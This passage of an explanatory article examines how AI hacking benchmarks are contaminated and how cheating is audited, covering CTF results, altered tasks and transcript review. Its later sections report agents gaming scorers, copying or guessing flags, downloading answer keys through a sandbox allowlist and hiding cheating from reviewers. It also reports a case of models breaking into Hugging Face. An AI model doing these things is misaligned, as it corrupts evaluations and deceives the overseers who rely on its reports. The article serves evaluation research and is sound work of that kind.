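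Partial credit can't explain Astra's fall, because a perfect score means that it reached code execution on all 41 tasks. The number of attempts might explain some of it. With 20 flaws, each flaw is worth 5 points, so 39.0 percent can't be the share of flaws that Astra exploited at least once. It looks like an average over repeated attempts. (All the new scores would fit a total of 200 attempts per model, with 78 successes for Astra and 23 or 11 for Sol.)

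If so, the old test's best-of-five rule is much more generous. Suppose Astra had a 39 percent chance of success on every attempt at every flaw. The share of flaws it exploited at least once in five attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.39)⁵ ≈ 92 percent

At the other extreme, Astra might succeed every time on some flaws and never on the rest. Extra attempts then wouldn't help, and the figure would stay at 39 percent. So under the old rule, Astra's score on the new flaws would be between 39 and 92 percent, a fall of between 8 and 61 points. Flaws differ a lot in how hard they are to exploit, so 92 percent is unlikely, but the true fall could still be well short of 61 points.

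The new tasks may also be harder, or even impossible. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution under the test's conditions. If, for example, only 14 do, the highest possible score is 70 percent, and Astra's 39.0 percent is more than half of that. Astra's perfect score on the old test shows that all 41 of its tasks can be solved somehow, but nobody has shown this for the new ones. The new test also includes official Chrome releases, whereas the old one runs V8 outside the full browser.

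Astra scored 100 percent on the old test even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried, so the test can't measure how much harder the tasks could have been before Astra began to fail. This ceiling also limits the gap between Astra's old and new scores, which makes it look less contaminated next to Sol, the weaker model. Statisticians often use odds instead of percentages when scores are near the top of the scale. Sol's odds of earning credit fell by a factor of 28, from about 3.7 to 1 on the old test to about 0.13 to 1 on the new one. Astra's fall can't be calculated this way because the odds at 100 percent are infinite.

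OpenAI could easily remove much of this uncertainty by reporting the share of attempts in which each model reached code execution on the 41 old flaws. Readers could then compare the two sets on a single measure.

The comparison between the models on the new flaws is much easier to interpret. Astra and Sol faced the same 20 flaws under the same scoring rule, so a flaw that can't be exploited lowers both scores. Sol is the older model, so it presumably hadn't seen these flaws either. Astra succeeded more than three times as often and used far fewer output tokens, so extra compute is an unlikely explanation. Twenty flaws is a small sample, but Astra also found and used two zero-days. The lead is good evidence that Astra is better than Sol at exploiting new V8 flaws, however much of its perfect score came from memory.

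### CTFusion

New CTF tasks appear all year. CTFtime listed 192 online competitions between January and August 2025, and organizers normally keep the tasks secret until the start. Lee and colleagues built CTFusion to test agents during these competitions.

Entering several agents in a real event under separate accounts would add fake teams to the rankings. If the agents shared an account, each could see which tasks the others had solved and would lose its own chance to solve them. CTFusion puts a program between the agents and the competition's server. The program shows each agent only its own progress, forwards the first correct flag for each task, and checks any later flags itself, so the organizers see a single ordinary team.

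Lee and colleagues entered five competitions in July and August 2025. They paired three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with two hacking agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, and allowed each pairing three attempts per task at about $3 each. They also ran the pairings under the same rules on 180 old tasks from NYU CTF Bench.

As mentioned earlier, the pairings solved an average of 14.4 percent of the old tasks and 6.3 percent of those in the live competitions. Every pairing did at least twice as well on the old tasks. The best, GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA, solved 19.4 percent of the old tasks and 9.7 percent of the live ones.

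To check whether the live tasks were simply harder, Lee and colleagues compared the events' CTFtime weights, which are based on past participation, past results and community votes. The live events had an average weight of 39.6, against 31.6 for the competitions behind NYU CTF Bench. The researchers call the two groups broadly comparable, but say the live events were harder on average. The live events' weights varied widely, with three at about 24 or 25 and the other two at 55 and 69. Each weight also covers a whole event, so it is a poor guide to the difficulty of individual tasks. The researchers don't claim to have separated the effect of difficulty from that of contamination.

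Comparing the models' gaps doesn't resolve this, because all three have cutoffs in 2024 or 2025 and could have seen any of the old tasks. Each model scored between 2.2 and 2.4 times as high on the old tasks as on the live ones, so their scores fell by about the same proportion. GPT-4.1's larger gap in points (9.8, against 6.3 for Claude) is therefore weak evidence that it had memorized more. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, so the old benchmark was enough to identify the best of them.

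The instruction not to use prior knowledge, described earlier, gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap between old tasks and live competitions comes from memory. It lowered the solve rate of D-CIPHER with GPT-4.1 and Gemini on the old tasks from 13.6 to 9.7 percent, and the same two pairings averaged 5.4 percent in the live competitions. If the instruction blocked memory completely and had no other effect, memory would explain a little under half of the gap. That assumption is very uncertain, because nobody can check that the models obeyed.

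Web search had a larger effect. When Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a search tool and told it to begin each task with a search, its average solve rate on the old tasks rose from 12.59 to 24.07 percent. Across three models and 180 tasks, that is about 62 additional solves. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag directly from an outside source. Attempts don't correspond exactly to solves, but the counts are close enough that copying could account for most of the increase.

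During a live competition there is normally no write-up to find, so testers can let agents search the web, as human competitors do. The researchers entered only the two agents without search. Entering the version with search too would have shown how much search helps when there is no solution to copy.

Milner and colleagues add that success rates like these describe groups of attempts and can't show which individual solves were genuine. Someone has to read the transcripts to determine that.

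### What human rankings add

Human teams in a live competition face the same new tasks as the AI, so their results measure difficulty independently of any model's training data. In effect, they take the place of model B in the formula.

In 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions, five of them CTFs. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, entered GPT-5 in three. The tasks in all of these competitions were new.

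| Model | Competition | Tasks solved | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | PicoCTF | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| Claude | Hack The Box AI vs Human | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| Claude | Airbnb (invitation only) | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |
| Claude | PlaidCTF | 0 | – |
| Claude | DEF CON qualifier | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 | ASIS CTF qualifier | – | 25th of 368 |
| GPT-5 | CorCTF | – | 49th of 474 |
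| GPT-5 | snakeCTF qualifier | – | 43rd of 518 |

Claude's results mostly followed the difficulty of the tasks, as one would expect from a model that was actually solving them. It solved 19 of 20 tasks at Hack The Box, and the one it missed had the lowest solve rate among humans, at about 14 percent. It solved none at PlaidCTF, where about 70 percent of the teams also solved nothing. Without the human results, Claude's performance across the two competitions could look erratic.

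GPT-5's rank at ASIS is more impressive. CTFtime gave that event a weight of 96, well above any event in the CTFusion study, and GPT-5 finished between two teams that CTFtime then ranked third and seventh in the world. It solved a cryptography task that only 32 of the 368 teams solved. GPT-5 took 35 minutes, while the median time for the human teams that solved it was almost six hours. However, the human times are measured from when the organizers published the task, so they include any time teams spent asleep or on other tasks.

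Rankings depend on which teams the organizers count. The 368 teams counted at ASIS are those that solved at least one task. Another 347 registered but solved nothing, and including them moves GPT-5 from the top 7 percent to the top 4 percent. Claude's rank at PicoCTF looks better than it would under the ASIS method, because the 10,460 teams counted there include nearly 4,000 that solved nothing.

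The people running the model also affect its rank. Palisade's staff pasted tasks into ChatGPT or used OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and when ChatGPT's solution failed, they showed it the error message. At Hack The Box, Claude started 32 minutes late because the researcher running it was moving into a new apartment. Anthropic calculates that if it had started on time, it would have come 22nd overall and first among the eight AI teams. In PicoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher was typing tasks into a chat window, and it sped up when it had Kali Linux.

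A rank can also change a lot during an event. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), by the developers of an agent called CAI, argues that well-built agents have effectively solved CTFs made up of separate puzzles. In one of its examples, CAI ranked 22nd of 8,129 teams after three hours but finished 859th, with 30 of 77 flags. (The developers had deliberately paused the agent in at least one competition.) In the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 tasks in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days. An early rank mostly reflects speed on the easier tasks, and agents can work on many of those at once.

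*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) avoids some of these problems by testing four agents, each with three Claude models, on the same new tasks from a live competition. The more advanced agents beat most human teams in about a fifth of the total running time.

Human teams now use AI as well, which makes the rankings harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 finishers at a large Hack The Box event in 2026 included AI agents. An AI that finishes tenth in such a field may mostly be competing against other AIs with human partners. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* describes easier competitions where the leading teams tie on points and speed decides the winner, so paying for more agents helps. One winning team ran several models in parallel, with another model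 passing useful discoveries between them. In April 2026, when the article appeared, AI still couldn't solve most tasks at the hardest events without help, but much stronger models have come out since.

Some competitions have teams defend a network against live attackers, who can change their methods in response. Memorized solutions help little there, but it is harder to keep conditions equal for every team. Claude came 10th of 28 teams in one such event in 2025, where the attackers targeted it less aggressively than they did the human teams, and 6th of 9 in a tougher one, where it didn't have to defend physical devices such as security cameras. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) covers a later contest with an all-AI team and concludes that AI couldn't yet match the best computer science students.

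### How new is "new"?

All these comparisons depend on a model's knowledge cutoff, and that date can be vague. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) introduces KEX-bench, which tests whether agents can exploit flaws in operating system kernels. The researchers counted a flaw published on the day of a model's cutoff as old. If a company gave only a month, they left out every flaw from that month. They couldn't sort the tasks for one model, Kimi K2.5, because they found no cutoff from a primary source. This left 16 clearly new combinations of agent, model and task in each of the benchmark's two settings, and these covered only three different flaws.

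OpenAI left at least a month between Astra's cutoff and the new flaws. A longer gap would be safer, because a fix can appear in V8's public code before anyone announces the flaw.

Companies also usually keep training a model after the main stage, and this later training can use material newer than the model's knowledge cutoff. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development over the previous several weeks while it strengthened safeguards, which included training the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably. There's no sign that this later work involved the June to August flaws, but the April cutoff doesn't rule that out, so readers have to rely on the company to know whether it did.

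The model behind a name may also change. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) warns that companies can update a hosted model, or point its name at a different version, outside the tester's control. It recommends running the agents being compared at the same time, or as close together as possible. Entrants in a live competition already run at the same time, but a tester who runs the old tasks in spring and the new ones in autumn may be comparing two different models.

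A flaw from after the cutoff can still closely resemble an earlier one. V8 flaws fall into familiar classes, and a model that has read many exploits for one class may need to change them only slightly to attack the next example. This skill is useful against V8 but might not carry over to a program with less public history. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) also offers the hypothesis that just knowing how CTF tasks are usually structured could raise a model's scores on tasks it has never seen.

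### Drifting difficulty and short lifespans

The mix of flaws can change from one period to the next, and this may affect a weak model more than a strong one. Lee and Brumley found that the public models they tested could build partial exploits for some flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in the browser, but not for flaws in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code as it runs. The type of flaw made little difference for Mythos Preview. A new test with more compiler flaws would therefore lower the public models' scores and leave Mythos Preview's about the same. The difference in gaps would then be wrong even if no model had memorized anything, because it assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores equally.

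Human solve rates can correct for some of this in competitions. Recent software flaws may have no comparable measure, because few people have tried to exploit them and even fewer have published their results.

New tasks also stop being new quickly. snakeCTF's organizers have posted a write-up of a task that GPT-5 solved, and Palisade put GPT-5's full transcripts on GitHub, so the solutions could end up in the next round of training data. OpenAI's June to August flaws will be old for any model whose training data runs past the summer of 2026.

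Tasks can become too easy just as fast. When ExploitBench appeared in May 2026, the best model achieved arbitrary code execution on fewer than half of the flaws. Less than four months later, Astra had achieved it on all of them.

A tester who keeps replacing the tasks can no longer compare this year's score directly with last year's. The tester can solve this by running the older model on the new tasks, as OpenAI did with Sol, but only while the older model is still available. Lee and colleagues wanted to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their experiment on suppressing memory, but Anthropic had already retired the original version.

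## Altering known tasks so that memory stops helping

Testers can rewrite old tasks so that a remembered answer fails, rather than always waiting for new flaws or competitions. If a model does much worse on a rewritten task that isn't much harder, it was probably relying on something it remembered about the original.

### A ladder of changes

Suppose a CTF task gives the agent a shop's website that shows an invoice to anyone who requests it by number. Invoice 7, which belongs to someone else, contains the flag. To solve the task, the agent has to notice that the site doesn't check who owns an invoice, and then read that one.

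A tester can change this task step by step, keeping the earlier changes. The table shows invented results for a model that makes 100 attempts at each version.

| Version | What the tester changes | What stops helping | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | – | 90 |
| New flag | The secret string in invoice 7 | A memorized flag | 88 |
| New names | Invoices become "receipts", and files and variables get new names | Matching the task's surface wording | 85 |
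| New parameters | The flag moves to receipt 4812 | A copied script that asks for number 7 | 52 |
| Moved flaw | The receipts page now checks who is asking, but the messages page doesn't | The remembered location of the flaw | 49 |
| Different software | A library's loan system, in another programming language, lacks the same check | Everything except the technique | 46 |

Most of the drop in successes comes when the parameters change, most likely because the model was replaying a published script in about a third of its attempts. The other drops are only a few points, which could easily be chance with 100 attempts per version. The 46 successes on the library system are the best estimate of how often the model can use the technique on a site it doesn't know.

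Other patterns would point to other causes. If the score collapsed as soon as the flag changed, the model had been submitting a memorized flag. If it collapsed when the names changed, that would suggest the model had recognized the task from its wording and recalled the solution. If it dropped only when the flaw moved, the model probably remembered where to look. A slow decline across all the versions is the hardest pattern to interpret, because it could come from a mix of these kinds of memory or from each version being slightly harder than the last.

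Angulo and colleagues want testers to choose the changes before they score anything, so they can't pick the changes that gave the result they hoped for. They count a fall in score larger than chance would explain as evidence of a problem, but not as proof.

Some test environments change task details automatically. *VAST* (2026) describes simulated attack scenarios that get new identifiers at every reset and, on some servers, new access tokens. Its developers can't say how many different versions this produces, because different details change on different servers.

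### Families of CTF tasks

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) introduces Evolve-CTF, a tool that turns one Python task into 24 versions with the same underlying weakness. It can rename everything in the code, add misleading comments, and insert loops, conditions and functions that have no effect. It can also run the result through an obfuscator, which makes the code hard to read by encrypting its text and compressing it. A reference solution then confirms that each version is still solvable.

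The researchers used 14 tasks from Intercode, an older CTF benchmark, and two from Cybench. They ran each of 13 model configurations five times on every version of each task, for a total of 1,040 runs per kind of change.

| Change to the code | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Misleading comments | 97.0% |
| Redundant conditions | 95.1% |
| Redundant functions | 94.3% |
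| Redundant loops | 88.5% |
| All four insertions | 64.0% |
| New names and all four insertions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscator | 28.4% |

The first score is high because the researchers chose tasks that earlier models could already solve reliably. Renaming variables lowered the score by less than one point, so the models weren't depending on familiar names.

Judging by the logs, the steep falls at the bottom of the table seem to come from the extra work needed to find the same weakness, rather than from contamination. The model ran out of its 200,000 tokens in 97.9 percent of the failures and used up its three tries on wrong flags in only 1.1 percent. With all four insertions, the models made almost twice as many tool calls as on the originals, many of them to search for the relevant lines.

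Evolve-CTF doesn't change what a program does, so a model that had memorized the original flag could still have submitted it successfully, however heavily the code was obfuscated. Three of the 16 tasks only require running the supplied program, and the models solved those even after obfuscation. If they solved all of them, their success rate on the other 13 obfuscated tasks was only about 12 percent. Memorized flags therefore probably explain very few of the original successes. A memorized method is harder to rule out, because every version in a family requires the same one.

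### Renamed tasks and the problem of choosing past successes

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) made smaller changes to reverse-engineering tasks, in which the agent has to work out what a compiled program does. They changed a task's name or reworded its description by hand, then tested each of three models on the tasks it had already solved.

On tasks from picoCTF, a competition for students, scores fell by at most 5 points. On tasks from NYU CTF Bench, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 7.7 points with either new names or new descriptions. A Codex model's score fell by 18.8 points with new names and 12.5 with new descriptions, and GPT-5's fell by 30 and 25. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the models memorized some things but also did genuine analysis, since they still solved most of the tasks they had solved before the changes.

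These falls are probably larger than the new wording alone would cause, because each model was tested only on tasks it had already solved, so its starting score was 100 percent by design. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of solving each of 25 tasks. It solves about 20 on the first try. If it attempts those 20 again, unchanged, it will solve only about 16, and its score will fall from 100 to 80 percent. Benkraouda and colleagues made one attempt per task and didn't rerun the unchanged tasks, so they can't separate this effect from the effect of the new wording. The samples were also small. GPT-5's percentages fit a set of 20 solved tasks, in which case its 30-point fall was a difference of 6 tasks.

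The larger drops also came on NYU CTF Bench, which showed less sign of memorization. The models could produce some complete picoCTF flags from the task descriptions alone, but no NYU flags. The NYU tasks are harder, so the models probably solved them less reliably, which would make the drop on a second attempt larger.

*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) has a better design for this purpose. The researchers tested seven models on over 1,000 bugs in their original form and over 1,000 in altered form. They prompted each model ten times per bug, so that a lucky first success wouldn't set the starting score.

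### Rewriting real software

Developers also change real programs in the course of ordinary work. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, took projects from CyberGym in which an agent had found the flaw and gave it neighboring versions of the code. Its results often flipped even though the flaw was still there. In the networking library Mongoose, the agent found the flaw in one version but missed it in the next, where a developer had split two function calls between separate files.

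Zhu and colleagues collected common kinds of edits from real projects and had a model apply 21 of them to CyberGym tasks. They rebuilt each edited program, ran its tests, and compared its outputs with the original's on inputs gathered over 48 hours of automated testing. They also checked that the input known to crash the original still crashed the edited version.

Natural edits lowered the average success rate across nine pairings of model and scaffold from 32.8 percent to 19.1 percent. Artificial edits of the kind used in earlier research, such as deleting comments, lowered it only to 26.9 percent. All nine did worse under the natural edits, but they were tested on the same small set of tasks, apparently about 10, judging by the published percentages.

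The fall seems more likely to come from agents struggling to follow the rearranged code than from memory no longer helping. A model that had memorized the crash-causing input could have submitted it again, and one that remembered where Mongoose's flaw was should have found it in both versions. Four-fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the edited code ended with an input that didn't trigger the flaw. Some models may still need familiar code to prompt their memory, and this experiment can't rule that out.

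Renaming had a much larger effect here than in the Python tasks, cutting GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 63.3 to 30 percent. This may be partly because the model doing the renaming chose plausible but misleading names. A tester can avoid adding such false clues by choosing neutral names.

### Separating memory from difficulty

As with new tasks, the main objection to altered tasks is that they may be harder. Changes can also make tasks easier. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that some obfuscation improved models' accuracy by removing misleading clues. Such gains could hide the accuracy a model loses when memory stops helping.

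Raising the agent's budget shows how much of a drop in its success rate comes from the extra work an edit creates. Zhu and colleagues tested this with six of the edits that hurt GPT-5.6 Sol most. At $2 per task, its success rate was about 33 points lower on the edited programs than on the originals. At $8, the gap was 19.8 points.

The researchers also tried four of the edits in reverse, and the direction mattered less than which edit they used. This is despite the expectation that if moving repeated code into a shared function makes a flaw harder to find, moving it back out should make the flaw easier to find. One possible explanation is that the model was used to the original code from its training. Another is that the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved in their original form. Results flip easily between versions, so if the original happened to suit the model, almost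 any edit may make it do worse.

Human solvers can provide a better estimate of difficulty, provided they haven't seen the task before. Each person should get only one version, because anyone who has solved the original knows the trick. Suppose 60 percent of people solve the original invoice task and 50 percent solve the version with new parameters. Their odds of success fall from 1.5 to 1 to even, so the change divides the odds by 1.5. The model solved the original in 90 percent of attempts, which is odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by 1.5 gives

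9 ÷ 1.5 = 6, and 6 ÷ (6 + 1) ≈ 86 percent

Difficulty alone would therefore lower the model's score from 90 to about 86 percent. It actually scored 52, which leaves 34 points to explain.

This calculation assumes that the change is equally hard for people and models, which often won't be true. A programmer may skip unused loops that take an agent thousands of tokens to process. An older model that can't have seen the original task is a closer match than a person. But such a model may be weak, and if it solves only 5 percent of the originals, its score can't fall by 30 points.

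A tester can avoid both problems by making the same changes to tasks newer than the model's cutoff. The drop in the model's score on those tasks estimates how much harder the changes make a task for that model, provided there are enough new tasks and they are of the same kind as the old ones. Honarvar et al., Benkraouda et al. and Zhu et al. did not calibrate their results in any of these ways.

The difficulty problem also affects altered benchmarks outside hacking. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) rewrites formal bug reports as the kind of request a developer would type to a coding assistant, and argues that the original tasks make agents look better than they are. But a typed request may contain less information than a full bug report, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model had memorized the original.

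### Giving the model repaired code

A tester can also repair the flaw and see whether the model still reports it. This is a negative control, a test in which the model should find nothing. If the shop's website now checks the owner of every invoice, a model that still reports the missing check may be recalling the original site.

In April 2026, Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that eight small models had all spotted a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Fort had given them the faulty function on its own. A reader then found that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired function, so Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but cleared the repaired code in only 6 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 called the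 repaired code vulnerable in every run, so their success on the faulty code is hardly evidence that they understood it.

Those three models came out in 2025, before the flaw was public, so they can't have memorized it. Instead, they were too quick to label code vulnerable, which is a common problem. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that leading models wrongly flagged between 15 and 46 percent of safe code samples.

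A tester who checks whether a model still reports a known flaw after its repair also needs to know how often the model raises false alarms. Repairs of flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff are a fairer comparison than ordinary safe code, because repaired code still looks a lot like the faulty version. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found that models trained to label vulnerable code without explaining their reasoning often flagged repaired code because of this resemblance. If the model reports 70 percent of the old flaws after their repair but only 30 percent of the new ones, memory becomes a good explanation for the difference.

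Repaired code may contain other flaws, so a model that reports a flaw in it isn't necessarily wrong. *From SFT to RL* (2026) counts an answer as wrong only if the model reports a flaw with exactly the same root cause as the repaired one, and marks reports of other flaws as unknown. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that the test also doesn't properly measure whether a model can tell repaired code from faulty code unless the model sees enough of the program.

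A correct answer can also come with a wrong explanation. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), fewer than 30 percent of responses contained correct reasoning about both the faulty and the repaired version of the same code.

The scaffold can change the result too. Fort, in *System Over Model*, put the same FreeBSD flaw through a scanner that challenges each finding in several rounds before accepting it. The six models, three of them from the earlier test, were now right about the repaired code in 17 of 18 runs, but found the flaw in only 13 of 18 runs on the faulty code. GPT-OSS-20b went from three false alarms to none. (Fort's company, AISLE, builds such systems and argues that they matter more than the model.)

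### What altered tasks miss

In many CTF tasks the hard part is spotting the trick, and most alterations don't change it. A model that has read a write-up of the invoice task may remember only that the site doesn't check who owns an invoice. That would still give it a head start even if the task had a different flag, names and parameters. Moving the flaw or changing the software removes more of this advantage, but the altered task may no longer test quite the same skill.

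Altered tasks can also miss overfitting to a whole class of tasks. A developer could generate thousands of websites with missing ownership checks and train a model on them. The model would then do well on every version in the ladder, including the library system, because it had learned to find that kind of flaw. But its score would be weak evidence of how well it handles other kinds.

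## Answers found during the test, and how transcripts reveal them

New and altered tasks guard against memorized answers. But an agent may still use its tools to find an answer it never saw in training, or to satisfy the scorer without using the skill the task was meant to test.

### Why a brand-new task isn't enough

Using a task newer than the model rules out training-data contamination, but not test-time leakage or grader gaming, which depend on how the tester set up the test. The tester may have left the flag in a file the agent can open, or the scorer may have a loophole. If the task uses a real flaw disclosed last week, the patch and several analyses may already be online.

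Hamin and Edelman, who introduced CAISI's late-2025 review of its own tests, say a model cheats if it solves a task through a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how the tester built it. CAISI's *Background* to the review adds that what counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. An agent can therefore cheat without breaking any stated rule or intending to cheat. The definition covers both leakage and grader gaming.

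### What CAISI found in its old transcripts

CAISI searched transcripts it had collected for other purposes. On Cybench, it found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task by finding a flag or walkthrough online, and one in which o3 did. No other model succeeded this way. The flag left in a configuration file, mentioned earlier, was a separate problem that cutting off the internet wouldn't have fixed.

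Grader gaming was more common. CAISI reviewed results on 15 tasks from its own version of CVE-Bench, which includes some private tasks. One task required the agent to send a specially formatted request that would put the server into an infinite loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding. The scorer checked only whether the server was down, so it recorded a success. Claude Opus 4 and three other OpenAI models also gamed the scorer. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, which points more to faults in those tasks than to a habit of one model.

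Overall, cheating produced a successful result in at least 0.3 percent of the Cybench transcripts and 4.8 percent of the CVE-Bench ones.

Unsuccessful attempts were far more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, usually by combining words from the task description, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of the guesses were right. Some models also edited their local copy of a target's code to remove its protections, which had no effect on the real server. An audit that counted all of these attempts would find a lot of cheating, even though cheating had barely changed the benchmark's scores.

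### An answer key within reach

In August 2026, the security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had got an answer during its test by downloading the benchmark's public repository, which included the solutions. As Paganini explains in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026), the test environment blocked most of the internet but allowed a short list of sites for installing software, including GitHub, which also hosted the repository.

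The model didn't hack anything, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), although the title makes this sound like an escape. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, acknowledged the leak but told WIRED that the model's use of it suggested weaker internal guardrails, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. AISI, which developed the testing software, replied that the environment had been set up wrongly, according to *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

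Both could be right, but the score is useless either way, because a correct answer copied from the repository doesn't show whether Kimi K3 can hack. Paganini thinks other models with the same access are probably finding the same shortcut unnoticed. That is a guess, but anyone who has run the benchmark in a similar environment could check it by searching the old transcripts for downloads from the repository.

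In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on ExploitGym, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### How to audit a transcript

To catch cases like these, testers have to check the transcripts of what the agent did. A single transcript can fill dozens of pages, and AISI analyzed almost 6,400 from one set of recent tests, so testers use a language model for the first pass.

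CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a typical system. The reviewing model receives the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what does and doesn't count. It outputs a confidence score from 1 to 10, a reason, and the numbers of the supporting messages. Three models review each transcript, and CAISI counts a detection if their average confidence is at least 5. People then check the cases where cheating seems to have led to a success.

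Knowing the intended solution makes it much easier for a reviewer to judge a transcript, because CTF organizers hide flags in all sorts of places and a proper solution can otherwise look like a shortcut. CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much and then narrowed the rules, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a case that the reviewer missed.

A tester can correct the resulting count for both kinds of error:

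true rate ≈ (share flagged × share of flags that people confirm) ÷ share of real cases that the reviewer catches

Suppose the reviewer flags 10 percent of transcripts, people confirm 90 percent of those, and the reviewer catches 75 percent of known cases. The estimated rate is 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.75, or 12 percent. The 75 percent figure is the least reliable, because the known cases are the ones people have already spotted, and the rest may be harder to catch.

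Asking an agent whether it cheated doesn't work well. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used an automated monitor to check five models' attempts at the institute's cyber tasks and found that all five sometimes tried to cheat. When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably mention it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. According to figures from AISI's charts reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87 percent of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the problem in 40 percent of cases.

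The rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). AISI also reviews the transcripts behind its published results by hand, and to its knowledge those results include no successful cheating, so the attempt rates don't mean that its published scores are too high by the same amount.

An audit can also examine many transcripts together. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, introduces Meerkat, a tool that groups similar transcripts and then sends an agent to investigate the suspicious groups. On Cybench, Meerkat found 16 cases of cheating among 464 successful runs (3.4 percent), spread over 13 tasks and four models.

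Meerkat also found cheating by a developer. The top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of agents that work at the command line, came with instruction files that contained the correct answers to some tasks. Stein and colleagues replaced the runs that referred to those files with the results of the next-best entry using the same model. The score fell from 81.8 to 71.7 percent, and the entry dropped from first place to 14th. A test of the model's honesty wouldn't find this kind of cheating, because the agent is only reading the files it was given.

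### Tracing each flag to its source

An agent may do something suspicious and still earn the flag honestly, so suspicious actions alone don't prove that it cheated. Milner and colleagues instead looked for evidence of a real attack before the point where each flag first appeared.

The data came from 1,435 attempts, each limited to $3 of model use. Two language models from different companies labelled every step without seeing the agent's reasoning, to reduce the risk that a judge would favor a model from its own family. The table breaks down the 1,056 flags, with some counts calculated from the published percentages.

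| What the transcript shows | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attacked the target, then the flag appeared | 770 | 72.9% |
| The agent worked the flag out in its reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| The flag appeared in the environment with no attack before it | 151 | 14.3% |
| The model recalled the flag from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| The agent looked the flag up | 8 | 0.8% |
| A lucky guess, a leak from the run's own context, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

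The last four rows add up to the 16.2 percent of flags that Milner and colleagues call unsupported. Most of these were exposed flags, which are harder to interpret than flags copied from a write-up. Listing a program's text to find a flag may be all that a beginner's task requires, but on a harder task it might reveal a flag that the organizers forgot to remove. Milner and colleagues admit that even a human reviewer can't always distinguish these cases on very simple tasks, so 16.2 percent is better read as the share of flags that need explaining than as a cheating rate.

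Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 cases without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with 93.5 percent of the verdicts that a solve was genuine and 86.7 percent of the verdicts that it lacked a demonstrated attack.

A simple keyword search couldn't replace this work. Milner and colleagues tried one that looked only at the command that produced the flag. It matched 28.2 percent of the solves backed by an attack and 29.0 percent of the unsupported ones, so it couldn't tell them apart. Doing so requires knowing the order of events, which a single command doesn't show.

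The unsupported share also varied by benchmark, from 8.6 percent on the small CTFTiny set to 31.0 percent on Cybench. Counting only solves backed by an attack lowered the six models' scores by 17.4 to 22.6 percent. Because the drop was similar for every model, the unsupported share seems to depend more on the benchmark than on the model. This rule also excludes flags that agents worked out in their reasoning, so it is too strict for some tasks.

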